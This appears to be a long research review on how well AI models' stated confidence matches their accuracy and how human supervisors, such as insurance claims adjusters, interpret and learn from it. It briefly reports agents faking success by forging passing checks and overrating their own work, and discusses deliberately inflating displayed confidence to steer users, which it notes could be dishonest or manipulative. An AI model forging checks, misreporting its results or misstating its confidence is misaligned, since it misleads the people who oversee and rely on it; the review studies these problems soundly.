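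Michael and colleagues' main explanation is statistical. A question's difficulty affects accuracy directly, but it affects confidence only through a noisy estimate of that difficulty. Confidence therefore stays closer to the middle than accuracy does.

### Newer models

Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, and their release documents include little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in nine recent reports. They note that OpenAI's GPT-4 report did describe how training with human feedback affected calibration. Later releases stopped including this information. Outside researchers have tested some models from mid-2026, but developers have already released newer versions.

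*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared models tested in June and July 2026 on a task with a clear right answer, telling AI-made portraits from real ones, and found that the match between confidence and accuracy had improved greatly. Most of the June models were overconfident. The most overconfident, Llama 4 Maverick, stated 87.5% confidence on average and was right 58.3% of the time. In July, the average confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.073 and 0.070, compared with 0.098 for the best June model.

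A model's average confidence can be close to its accuracy even if its confidence barely varies. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models on answering questions from evidence, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers 90% to 100% confidence. Claude Fable 5's confidence varied more. When the evidence was not buried, it gave 97 of 123 answers at least 90% confidence, and 94.8% of those were right, almost exactly matching its stated confidence. Another 20 answers had confidence in the 80s, averaging 86.2%, but only 13 were right. The 95% interval for the accuracy of those 20 answers is about 43% to 82%, so even this small sample suggests that a supervisor should have checked them.

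On much harder work, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol was badly overconfident. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. It then stated a probability for each one and spent about three weeks on them. Its average forecast was 61.7%, but it settled only nine (10.3%) of the 87 conjectures that were clearly stated and still open, with computer-checked proofs. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time.

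Part of that gap comes from how the list was made. A model that picks problems it rates as solvable will tend to pick ones whose difficulty it has underestimated. The model also made these forecasts before starting work, whereas an adjuster normally sees confidence in a finished answer. Even so, the forecasts were useful for choosing between problems. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.714, though that figure is uncertain because there were only nine successes.

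### Separating right answers from wrong ones

AUROC measures how well a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviewed published results on factual questions and found that most AUROC values fell between 0.70 and 0.85. One method, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4o-mini scored lower, from 0.68 to 0.72, when writing biographies.

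Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. If the model had handled 1,000 claims and got 750 right, staff would have to redo 390 correct decisions to remove most of the wrong ones. With an AUROC of 0.85, the loss would be about 28%, or 210 correct decisions. The loss would fall below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more, which they had not seen any method reach on questions that depend heavily on knowledge.

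These percentages come from a simulation, and two systems with the same AUROC can require different amounts of checking if their errors fall at different confidence levels. Several of the models in the review are now old, and the review focuses on models answering from memory, without a search engine. Still, even when a model is well calibrated, a supervisor has to check many correct answers to catch the wrong ones.

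Ties in stated confidence make the problem worse. In Jothi (2026, *Beveridge*), five general models made decisions about documents, such as whether an invoice exceeded a limit, and stated a probability for every option. Each model gave the same maximum confidence to a large share of its answers, from 23% to 67% depending on the model. Jothi then calculated how many decisions an organisation could automate, starting with the most confident, while keeping accuracy at 95% or above. The organisation has to automate all answers with equal confidence or none of them, because nothing distinguishes them. For every model, fewer than 95% of the answers tied at maximum confidence were right, so the organisation could not automate any decisions.

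The claims desk has the same problem. Its recommendations with 95% stated confidence are right only 90% of the time, so it could automate nothing if it required 95% accuracy. With the target lowered to 90%, two of Jothi's five models could have handled more than 70% of the decisions, but the other three still could not have handled any.

Jothi's own model did much better, automating 76% of decisions at the 95% target. It is small by current standards, with 398 million parameters, and it chooses among fixed options instead of writing text. Its probabilities vary more finely than those the general models write out, and Jothi calibrated them after training. It was also more accurate, which explains part of its advantage. The comparison also favoured it because more than half of the test answers came from Jothi's own benchmark, the general models ran with extended reasoning off or set low, and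 the leading commercial models were not included. On one public test, the small model was very underconfident. Only 14% of its answers had confidence of 80% or more, and 97.1% of those were right.

### Why models misstate their confidence

One proposed cause of the mismatch is that models generate their stated confidence as text, which they learn to write from people, and so they reproduce people's tendency to use round numbers. On LifeEval, the chat models' confidence was a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of answers, compared with 61.1% for the reasoning models.

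A model's written confidence can also be far higher than the confidence implied by its token probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared the two in five small open models on a difficult ten-option exam. The models were right between 16% and 29% of the time. Their written confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by their token probabilities. On easier tests the two were usually closer, and the written confidence was sometimes better calibrated. These models had at most about seven billion parameters, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about the largest models.

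Models also tend to overrate their own responses. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six open models the same questions and answers, presenting each answer once as the model's own reply and once as part of the user's message. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how the researchers measured it. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with a difference of 8 to 22 points.

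This suggests a simple remedy in which a developer pastes the model's answer into a new user message before asking how likely it is to be right. In the experiments, this improved calibration without retraining. But the main test asked for confidence in all four options of each question, three of which were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved the calibration scores. Those scores do not show whether the remedy would help an adjuster pick out the bad recommendations.

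A third proposed cause is the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model to follow instructions, using example conversations and often people's preferences between responses. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the six models before and after this training. On average, accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points, but ECE also rose, by 0.131. In the smaller of their two Qwen3 models, ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.24.

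Earlier work offers two explanations for the damage to the match between confidence and accuracy. The automated judges that developers train on human preferences tend to favour confident responses, whether or not those responses are right. Training on preferences can also concentrate probability on one favoured answer at the expense of plausible alternatives. However, the before-and-after comparison covers the whole training stage, so it cannot show how much of the damage comes from training on preferences.

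Scoring rules add to the problem. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization Are Different Facets*, point out that tests usually mark answers only as right or wrong, which rewards guessing. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, an answer with a 10% chance of being right is still worth giving. The same kind of reward in training does not push a model to state its confidence accurately, because the stated confidence does not affect the score.

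### Training with a calibration reward

Developers can make the confidence count. In a method called RLCR, the model answers a question, states a confidence *c*, and receives

reward = y − (c − y)²

where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second is the Brier penalty, so a wrong answer costs less when the model states low confidence. If the answer has a probability *q* of being right, the expected reward is

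q² − (c − q)²

As with the Brier score alone, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating the true probability, *q*, that its answer is correct. The expected reward is then *q*², which grows with *q*, so the model still gains by finding answers that are more likely to be correct.

In practice the method can improve calibration without improving discrimination. When Wang and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. They traced the failure to how the model stated confidence before training. In three open models, fewer than 5% of responses had confidence below 50%, and even wrong answers usually came with high confidence. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model based on the responses it generates, so a model that almost never states low confidence gets little training on when low confidence would be rewarded.

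They also worked out how strong this effect is. In a simplified model of the training, the push towards any confidence value is

push = π × (u − ū)

where π is how often the model states that value, *u* is its expected reward, and ū is the average reward over all the values the model states. Take an answer with a 60% chance of being right, for which the model states either 95% or 60%. The expected Brier penalties, as before, are 0.3625 and 0.24. If the model states 60% half the time, the push towards it is about 0.031. If it states 60% only once in 100 tries, the push is about 0.0012, some 25 times weaker. The model can reduce its average overconfidence by moving between a few high values, without learning which answers deserve low ones.

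Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale before the reward training starts. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the share of responses that were right and its own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the right responses get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average across all 50 is 60%. They pick equal numbers of examples for each target value, because otherwise 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 100%. The model learns to state its confidence from all the examples but learns the reasoning only from the right ones, so that it does not copy mistakes.

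Across 16 sets of questions, this extra stage improved both calibration and discrimination for all five training methods tested, while accuracy stayed about the same. Most experiments used the same small model, and the training needs questions with answers that software can check, which an insurer would find hard to supply for disputed claims.

It is unclear how much such training can help. Yona and colleagues suspect that models often lack the information needed to tell their true statements from their false ones. If so, no reward could make them report it. They cite evidence that methods for reading truthfulness from a model's internal state generalize poorly to new material. The gains from CalibSFT show that at least some of the problem lies in how models express their confidence, but not how much of it would remain after better training.

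### Confidence on long tasks

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database. An insurer's agent might read a claim, look up the policy, request an invoice and draft a decision. A supervisor who sees high confidence in one step can overestimate the chance that the whole task is right. If a task takes five steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, and the agent cannot recover from a mistake, it has about a 77% chance of getting the whole task right.

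*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) proposes that the confidence an agent states at each step should be the probability that the whole task will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. The final result can usually be judged, but it is often unclear whether a single step is right, because several different next steps may be acceptable. An adjuster could also use this probability to intervene before the agent finishes.

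Agents often judge their finished work too favourably. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents built on Google's Gemini predicted a 77% success rate after finishing their work, but the actual rate was 22%. Asking agents to look for bugs in the work, instead of asking whether it was right, tended to give the best calibration.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, asking each agent for its confidence after it had finished. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates successes from failures, had generally improved on simulated airline customer-service tasks. It had not improved on GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling tasks for general assistants,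 where some of the latest models did worse than earlier ones.

The airline tasks also show that mistakes in the ground truth can look like overconfidence. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50 tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26. Calibration looked much better on those than on the full set.

Outside checks can make up for an agent's poor judgement of its own work. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), software-engineering agents overlooked their mistakes in their reasoning in 76% of cases, but still solved 72% of their tasks because failing tests and error messages exposed the problems. Agents operating a computer through its screen usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of their tasks, since they had less feedback to help fix them. Some agents also faked success, for example by forging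 a passing check, most often on open-ended tasks with no automatic check. Insurance claims work has some checks of this kind, such as whether the policy was in force on the date of the damage, but no software test can settle whether wear or a storm caused a roof to fail.

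## How people read a confidence statement before they have a track record

An adjuster in the first week with a new system has not yet seen how often the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right. The adjuster can judge the system's reliability only from the number, the wording and any explanation beside it. People respond to all three, even when these cues don't indicate whether the answer is right. Without help, few people notice when stated confidence is too high or too low.

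### What readers think the number means

The eight chatbot users interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked its work. Several switched between meanings during a single interview. An adjuster who reads "95%" as the chance of being right expects one bad recommendation in 20 and may look for it, while one who thinks the system has already verified the claim has little reason to check.

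The same researchers then showed 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer each, about plant care, a physics problem or a drug dose. Participants rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average when they saw a high-confidence indicator and 3.62 when they saw a low-confidence one. The difference is small, given that the numerical indicators were 85% and 30%, but with only one answer each, participants had no other confidence level for comparison. Displayed confidence affected people's estimates much more in Li and Steyvers' visual task, where they judged a series of answers.

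Displaying uncertainty can discourage people from checking an AI's answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking the uncertainty of individual tokens made participants agree with the AI more often, but did not make them better at detecting its errors. Marking the uncertainty of relations within the answer led participants to click fewer links and run fewer web searches, although they agreed with the AI no more often. They may have treated the uncertainty display as a substitute for looking things up.

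### What people infer from an explanation

Many systems show no confidence figure, so readers have to infer the system's confidence from its explanation. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) measured how much of a model's own confidence reaches readers this way. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions, and the researchers computed each model's confidence from its token probabilities. They showed 122 participants the questions, answers and ordinary explanations, but not the confidence, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The table gives the results for these explanations and for explanations worded to match the model's confidence.

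| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE, readers of ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE, readers of matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUROC, model's own confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUROC, readers of ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUROC, readers of matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

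Readers given ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' token probabilities separated the two fairly well. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. They call the difference in expected calibration error the calibration gap, which arose mainly because readers overestimated the models' accuracy.

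Part of the calibration gap may come from the choice of questions. The researchers spread them across the range of model confidence, so the set included more hard questions than usual. GPT-4o mini was right on 63% of the trivia questions in the experiment, compared with 85% in a larger sample. A reader who knew how accurate the model normally was would have overestimated its accuracy here. This would not explain the discrimination gap, because AUROC does not depend on the average level of confidence.

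Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may be why a model's explanations sound surer than its own probabilities warrant, since people tend to prefer detailed explanations. Automated judges' bias towards confident responses may add to the effect. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that these judges score an otherwise identical response higher when it comes with a higher confidence number. The model may also commit to an answer and then write whatever text best fits it, which would make the explanation sound like an argument for that answer.

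### Wording and length

In a second experiment, with 179 participants, the models wrote explanations that said they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever their actual confidence. Readers' estimates rose with each level of stated confidence for all three models. So plain phrases can convey degrees of confidence, even if readers disagree about the exact probabilities behind them.

Readers also gave higher estimates when answers came with long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) than with short ones (24 to 34 words), and the lowest estimates when they saw only the answer and the model's stated confidence, in about nine words. The extra text did not help them find errors. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, a difference that could easily be chance. An adjuster might therefore find a roof denial more convincing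 when it comes with a long paragraph about policy exclusions, even if the paragraph adds no evidence about the roof.

Length does not always have this effect. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), the length of a chatbot's answers did not predict how much it persuaded people. But the versions in that experiment differed by only about 21 words, far less than the long and short explanations did.

To estimate the benefit of honest wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses in which the phrase a participant saw matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, the matching phrase was "not sure" for confidence up to 65%, "somewhat sure" up to 75% and "sure" above that. Matched wording closed about 65% of the discrimination gap for GPT-3.5, 35% for PaLM 2 and 51% for GPT-4o mini. Readers of GPT-4o mini's matched explanations had a lower expected calibration error than the model itself.

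These gains are simulated, since no participant used a system whose wording always matched its confidence. The researchers also picked the cut-offs that worked best on the same responses, which makes the results look better than they would on new responses. But averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, readers' results were still better than with ordinary explanations, with an ECE of 0.203 and an AUROC of 0.649.

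Recognizing doubtful answers did not help participants find better ones. In the multiple-choice experiments, they also gave their own answers, which were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence. Most participants knew too little about the subjects. On the questions where they overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. An adjuster who doubts an answer has other ways to check it, such as calling the contractor or sending an engineer to look at the roof.

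### When the stated confidence is misleading

In Steyvers and colleagues' simulation, wording helped because it matched the model's confidence. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when stated confidence is misleading. The 184 participants worked on 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. They answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's suggestion labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was a script that gave the right answer to 10 of the 20 puzzles. In a pilot, people working alone had solved about 26%.

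The researchers called the AI's confidence calibrated when it was high for a right suggestion or low for a wrong one, which was the case in eight puzzles. In seven others they reversed this, making the confidence miscalibrated, and in the remaining five the AI expressed medium confidence. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after calibrated suggestions and by only 2 points after miscalibrated ones.

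Two ratios describe the mistakes behind these results. The automation bias ratio divides the number of people who ended up wrong by the number who stayed right, among those who were right at first and then saw a wrong suggestion. The conservatism bias ratio divides the number who stayed wrong by the number who corrected themselves, among those who were wrong at first and then saw a right suggestion. A ratio above 1 means the mistake was more common than the correct answer.

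| Suggestions | Automation bias (95% interval) | Conservatism bias (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.14 (0.09–0.21) | 0.54 (0.45–0.66) |
| Miscalibrated | 0.46 (0.34–0.62) | 6.29 (4.98–7.95) |
| High confidence | 0.46 (0.34–0.62) | 0.53 (0.44–0.65) |
| Medium confidence | 0.07 (0.05–0.12) | 1.44 (1.11–1.86) |
| Low confidence | 0.14 (0.09–0.21) | 5.96 (4.73–7.51) |

Miscalibration made both mistakes more common, but it increased conservatism bias more. When the AI was right but stated low confidence, most people who had started with a wrong answer failed to correct it. Underconfidence could similarly lead a claims adjuster to reject a sound recommendation and keep a mistaken first impression.

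The ratios for calibrated and miscalibrated suggestions are nearly the same as those for high-confidence and low-confidence ones. This follows from the design, which counted a suggestion as miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. The simplest explanation is that participants followed the confidence label. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may also have sensed when confidence didn't match correctness, because they rated calibrated suggestions as more useful. But that difference was small, 2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.48 for high-confidence suggestions and 1.87 for low-confidence ones.

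The 20-point gain is also more than a supervisor should expect from ordinary calibration. In the calibrated puzzles, high confidence always meant a right answer and low confidence always meant a wrong one, which is far more than calibration requires. In the miscalibrated puzzles, this pattern was always reversed.

All participants saw the same puzzles and suggestions in the same order, so practice or differences in difficulty could explain some of the gap. The first three puzzles had no wrong or miscalibrated suggestions, because the researchers did not want people to distrust the AI from the start. People who see an early error might rely on the labels less.

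### Whether people notice miscalibration

Most real miscalibration is subtler than a reversed confidence label. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used an AI that correctly identified whether a photo came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco 70% of the time. The 126 participants were split into three groups of 42, for which the AI's average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%. Each participant did ten practice tasks without learning the right answers, then said whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident.

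Of the 42 people with the overconfident AI, 11 recognized that it was overconfident, and 12 of the 42 with the underconfident AI recognized that it was underconfident. Guessing among the three options would have produced about 14 correct answers in each group. Even careful participants could have made this mistake, because without the right answers they could only compare the AI's suggestions with their own, and people working alone were right about 65% of the time. Most participants assumed that the AI's confidence was accurate, and average trust in the AI was about the same in all three groups.

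The miscalibration still affected their decisions in 30 further tasks. Compared with the calibrated group, people with the overconfident AI over-relied on it 13 percentage points more, and people with the underconfident AI under-relied on it 10 points more. Advice from the calibrated AI raised accuracy by 11.9 points, compared with 7.2 for the overconfident AI and 6.5 for the underconfident one. An adjuster could be misled by a ten-point error in confidence without noticing it.

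In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told 126 new participants whether their AI was calibrated and gave them the right answers during practice. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now identified the problem. Among people with the overconfident AI, over-reliance fell from 41.3% to 31.6%, but under-reliance rose from 73.2% to 80.4%. Their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, which was not significantly different from the 7.2-point gain without this help. People with the underconfident AI did not improve significantly either.

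The warning that the AI misjudged its own confidence led participants to doubt its answers as well as its stated confidence, although it was still right 70% of the time. A better response to the overconfident AI would have been to subtract about ten points from its stated confidence and otherwise use its advice as before. The warning may have made this harder, because its example described an AI that claimed 90% confidence and was right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. An insurer that tells adjusters a system is overconfident should therefore also tell them by how much, and how often its recommendations are right.

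### The case for adjusting confidence on purpose

All this evidence seems to favour showing calibrated confidence. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that it may not be the best thing to show. Their argument has four premises:

1. The purpose of showing confidence is to improve the person's final decision, so designers should judge a display by the decisions that follow.
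2. People do not make the best use of calibrated confidence. In data from four tasks, participants changed their responses only about half the time after seeing advice, although the advice was right more often than they were.
3. Their reactions are predictable. A small neural network predicted whether someone would respond to a piece of advice with an AUROC above 0.81.
4. A developer who can predict the reaction can choose the displayed confidence that leads to the best decisions on average, without changing the recommended answer.

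If all four hold, the best confidence to display will often differ from the calibrated one. The researchers turned calibrated confidence *c* into displayed confidence *d* with

log(d / (1 − d)) = β + α × log(c / (1 − c))

and chose α and β to get the best decisions from their model of human behaviour. The formula resembles Li and Steyvers' equation for how a supervisor reads confidence, so a developer could use it to cancel a supervisor's misreading. Suppose a supervisor has no baseline trust and a sensitivity of 0.5. This person reads a displayed 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, as odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. To leave the supervisor believing 90%, the developer would have to display odds of 81 to 1, or 98.8%.

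Vodrahalli and colleagues tested whether raising an AI's stated confidence could make the people it advises more accurate. The tasks were identifying art periods, recognizing cities, detecting sarcasm and estimating income from census data. They recruited 50 people for each task and randomly showed them either the AI's original confidence or a version that was mostly higher. The higher confidence improved people's final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. When the researchers repeated two of the tasks in Britain, the higher confidence raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for art and 1.7 for cities.

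The advice in these experiments, an average of earlier participants' answers that stood in for an AI's, was much more accurate than the people receiving it. On the art task, it was right about 90% of the time, while individuals working alone scored 64%. Almost anything that made people follow the advice more often would therefore have helped. A claims adjuster, though, may have an engineer's report that the system never received, and inflated confidence could persuade the adjuster to drop a correct objection. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study experts.

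They also did not study how people's reactions change over time. Participants got no feedback on individual questions, and the method assumes that the way each person reads confidence stays fixed. A supervisor who sees outcomes would find that answers marked 98.8% are wrong about one time in ten, instead of the expected one in 82. If the supervisor then discounts the numbers further, the adjustment stops working, and inflating them again would repeat the problem.

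Adjusting the stated confidence may also be dishonest towards the supervisor. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their AI can mislead its users, and say the method is not ready for practical use. A supervisor who reads a calibrated 90% as 75% also has a false belief, but the adjusted number corrects it only if the developer has predicted that supervisor's reaction correctly. The experiments used the same formula for everyone, so a person who took the numbers literally would have been misled. A claims adjuster who signs a denial partly because the screen showed 98.8% is also answerable for that decision, and could not defend it properly without knowing that the figure meant 90%.

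The developer's interests may also differ from those of the people affected. Li and colleagues warn that someone with a vested interest could adjust confidence to manipulate users. For example, an insurer could raise the confidence displayed for denials, which save it money, and say the change helps adjusters use the system better. Fregosi and colleagues add that distorted confidence may be a useful nudge in simple settings but can increase both automation bias and conservatism bias when the stakes are high.

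### Making calibrated confidence easier to use

Some of the same benefit may be possible without misstating the probability. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) shows that calibrated confidence can mislead even a rational person who has information that the system lacks. Suppose an adjuster forms an opinion of each recommendation before seeing the system's confidence, and the four combinations below are equally common.

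| Share of recommendations that are right | System states 60% | System states 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Adjuster doubts the recommendation | 70% | 65% |
| Adjuster agrees with the recommendation | 50% | 95% |

The system is perfectly calibrated, since the two columns average 60% and 80%. The adjuster's opinion is also informative, because recommendations the adjuster agrees with are right more often on average. But if the adjuster wants to accept only recommendations with at least a two-in-three chance of being right, the best policy in doubtful cases is to accept the answers marked 60% and reject those marked 80%. An adjuster who reasonably gives more weight to higher confidence would never adopt that policy.

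Calibrating confidence separately for each level of the adjuster's own confidence would fix this. In doubtful cases, the system would then show 70% and 65% instead of 60% and 80%. Each number would still match the share of right answers, and an adjuster who gave more weight to higher confidence would make the right decisions. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that perfect agreement of this kind can also help people learn the best policy more efficiently.

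Recalibrating an AI's confidence to fit people's own has shown only a small benefit so far. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) describes an experiment in which 703 people guessed the colour of a card drawn from a pile they could partly see, with help from a perfectly calibrated AI. The researchers varied how well the AI's confidence fitted the players' own by changing which cards the players saw. Players whose first guess was not the best one switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often in the better-aligned groups than in the worst-aligned group, but these groups had also seen different cards. When the researchers kept the cards the same and only recalibrated the AI's confidence, players made the best guess about 2 percentage points more often. To use this method, an insurer would have to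 ask adjusters for their own opinion before showing them the system's, and collect enough claims with known outcomes to recalibrate each combination of the two.

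## How trust in the signal changes with feedback

Supervisors who see how cases turn out can compare the AI's stated confidence with the results and adjust how much they trust it. In short experiments that reveal the right answer after every judgement, most people learn to allow for an AI that is consistently overconfident or underconfident. They find it much harder to adjust when the signal is reversed, so that higher confidence means the AI is less likely to be right. A handful of confident errors can also leave them cautious long after the AI has returned to normal. Longer studies are rare, and the main ones measure how people respond to an AI's answers without showing them any stated confidence.

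### Learning to correct for a misleading signal

In the experiment by Li and Steyvers, 200 people each judged 50 answers from an AI. On each trial, a participant watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw the AI's answer as to which colour was most numerous and its stated confidence, to the nearest 10%. The participant said whether the answer was right, found out immediately, and earned a cent for a correct judgement. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the animation didn't help. Because the AI was right half the time, participants could beat chance only by learning how its confidence related to its accuracy.

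Each participant had one of four versions of the AI, chosen at random.

| Version | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People with the overconfident AI began by accepting 62% of its wrong answers. By the last ten trials, they accepted 19% of the wrong answers and 92% of the right ones. They had raised the level of confidence they required before believing the AI, whereas people in the city-photo experiment only became more suspicious when Li, Yang and colleagues warned them that their AI was overconfident.

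People found the reversed AI harder to learn. Misleading labels had already fooled people in Fregosi and colleagues' logic puzzles, and in Li and Steyvers's study, 50 rounds of feedback corrected the problem for only some participants. Li and Steyvers counted people as non-learners if they got no more than 60% of the last 20 trials right. Non-learners made up 44% of the group with the reversed AI, compared with less than 15% in the other groups. The cut-off is rough, since about 13% of people guessing at random would score above it.

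By the end, the non-learners' estimated sensitivity to the AI's confidence was almost exactly zero, so they had learned to ignore the signal but not to use it in reverse. An adjuster who reaches that point is no longer misled by the AI's confidence, but can't use it to choose which claims to check.

### What one outcome does to a supervisor's belief

Li and Steyvers explain the learning by letting trust in the system, *b*, and trust in the signal, *w*, change over time. In their equation, the log-odds of a person's estimate *v* that an answer is right are *b* plus *w* times the log-odds of the stated confidence *c*. After each outcome, the person compares the estimate with what happened. The prediction error is

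δ = g − v

where *g* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Both kinds of trust then move in proportion to that error:

new b = b + α × δ

new w = w + α × δ × log(c / (1 − c))

The learning rate α sets how far one outcome moves *b* and *w*, and it can differ between the two. This update is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, from a 1972 theory of Pavlovian conditioning.

For example, a supervisor might start with the experiment's average values, *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69, and have an illustrative learning rate of 0.1. If the system's stated confidence is 90%, or 2.20 in log-odds, the supervisor's estimate is 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12 in log-odds, or 89%. If the answer is wrong, the prediction error is −0.89, so *b* falls by 0.09 and *w* by 0.20. If the answer is right, the prediction error is only 0.11, and both rise slightly.

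| | b | w | Belief in a 90% answer | Belief in a 60% answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 0.60 | 0.69 | 89% | 71% |
| After a wrong answer at 90% | 0.51 | 0.49 | 83% | 67% |
| After a right answer at 90% | 0.61 | 0.71 | 90% | 71% |

The error also lowers the supervisor's belief in answers marked 60%, although it provides no direct evidence about them. The supervisor would need to see seven right answers in a row marked 90% to regain the original belief in a 90% answer.

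The effect of an error depends on the stated confidence. At 50%, the log-odds are zero, so an error lowers trust in the system and leaves trust in the signal unchanged. If an answer marked 10% turns out wrong, trust in the system falls but trust in the signal rises, because the low confidence was a good warning. The claims desk's system states only 60%, 80% or 95%, so in this model every error lowers both kinds of trust and every success raises both. An adjuster would therefore find it harder to work out that a system is accurate but its confidence is uninformative, or the reverse.

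With values fitted to each person, the model matched 75% of the participants' judgements. At the starting values, a supervisor thinks an answer is as likely to be right as wrong when the AI's stated confidence is about 30%. People with the overconfident AI ended with *b* at −1.9 and *w* at about 2.8, which raises that threshold to about 66%. The best cut-off for that AI was 75%, so they had made most of the correction for its overconfidence in 50 trials.

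### Why errors weigh more than successes

In the worked example, the error changed both kinds of trust about eight times as much as the success did, although the learning rate was the same. The supervisor expected a right answer, so a wrong one was much more surprising. This difference is not a bias, because if answers marked 90% are right 90% of the time and the supervisor believes them at 90%, nine small increases balance each large decrease and the belief stays accurate.

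A bias would mean learning faster from errors than from successes of equal surprise. For answers at a single confidence level that are right with probability *q*, the supervisor's belief then settles around

v / (1 − v) = (α after success / α after error) × q / (1 − q)

A supervisor who learns twice as fast from the AI's errors as from its correct answers would treat odds of 9 to 1 as 4.5 to 1. If the AI states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, this supervisor would expect it to be right only about 82% of the time, however much experience they have with it.

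Research on automation before language models found that failures lower people's trust much more than successes raise it. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports this imbalance, and also that an average person's trust stabilizes with repeated use. Some of the imbalance would appear even if people were unbiased, because they expect machines to work.

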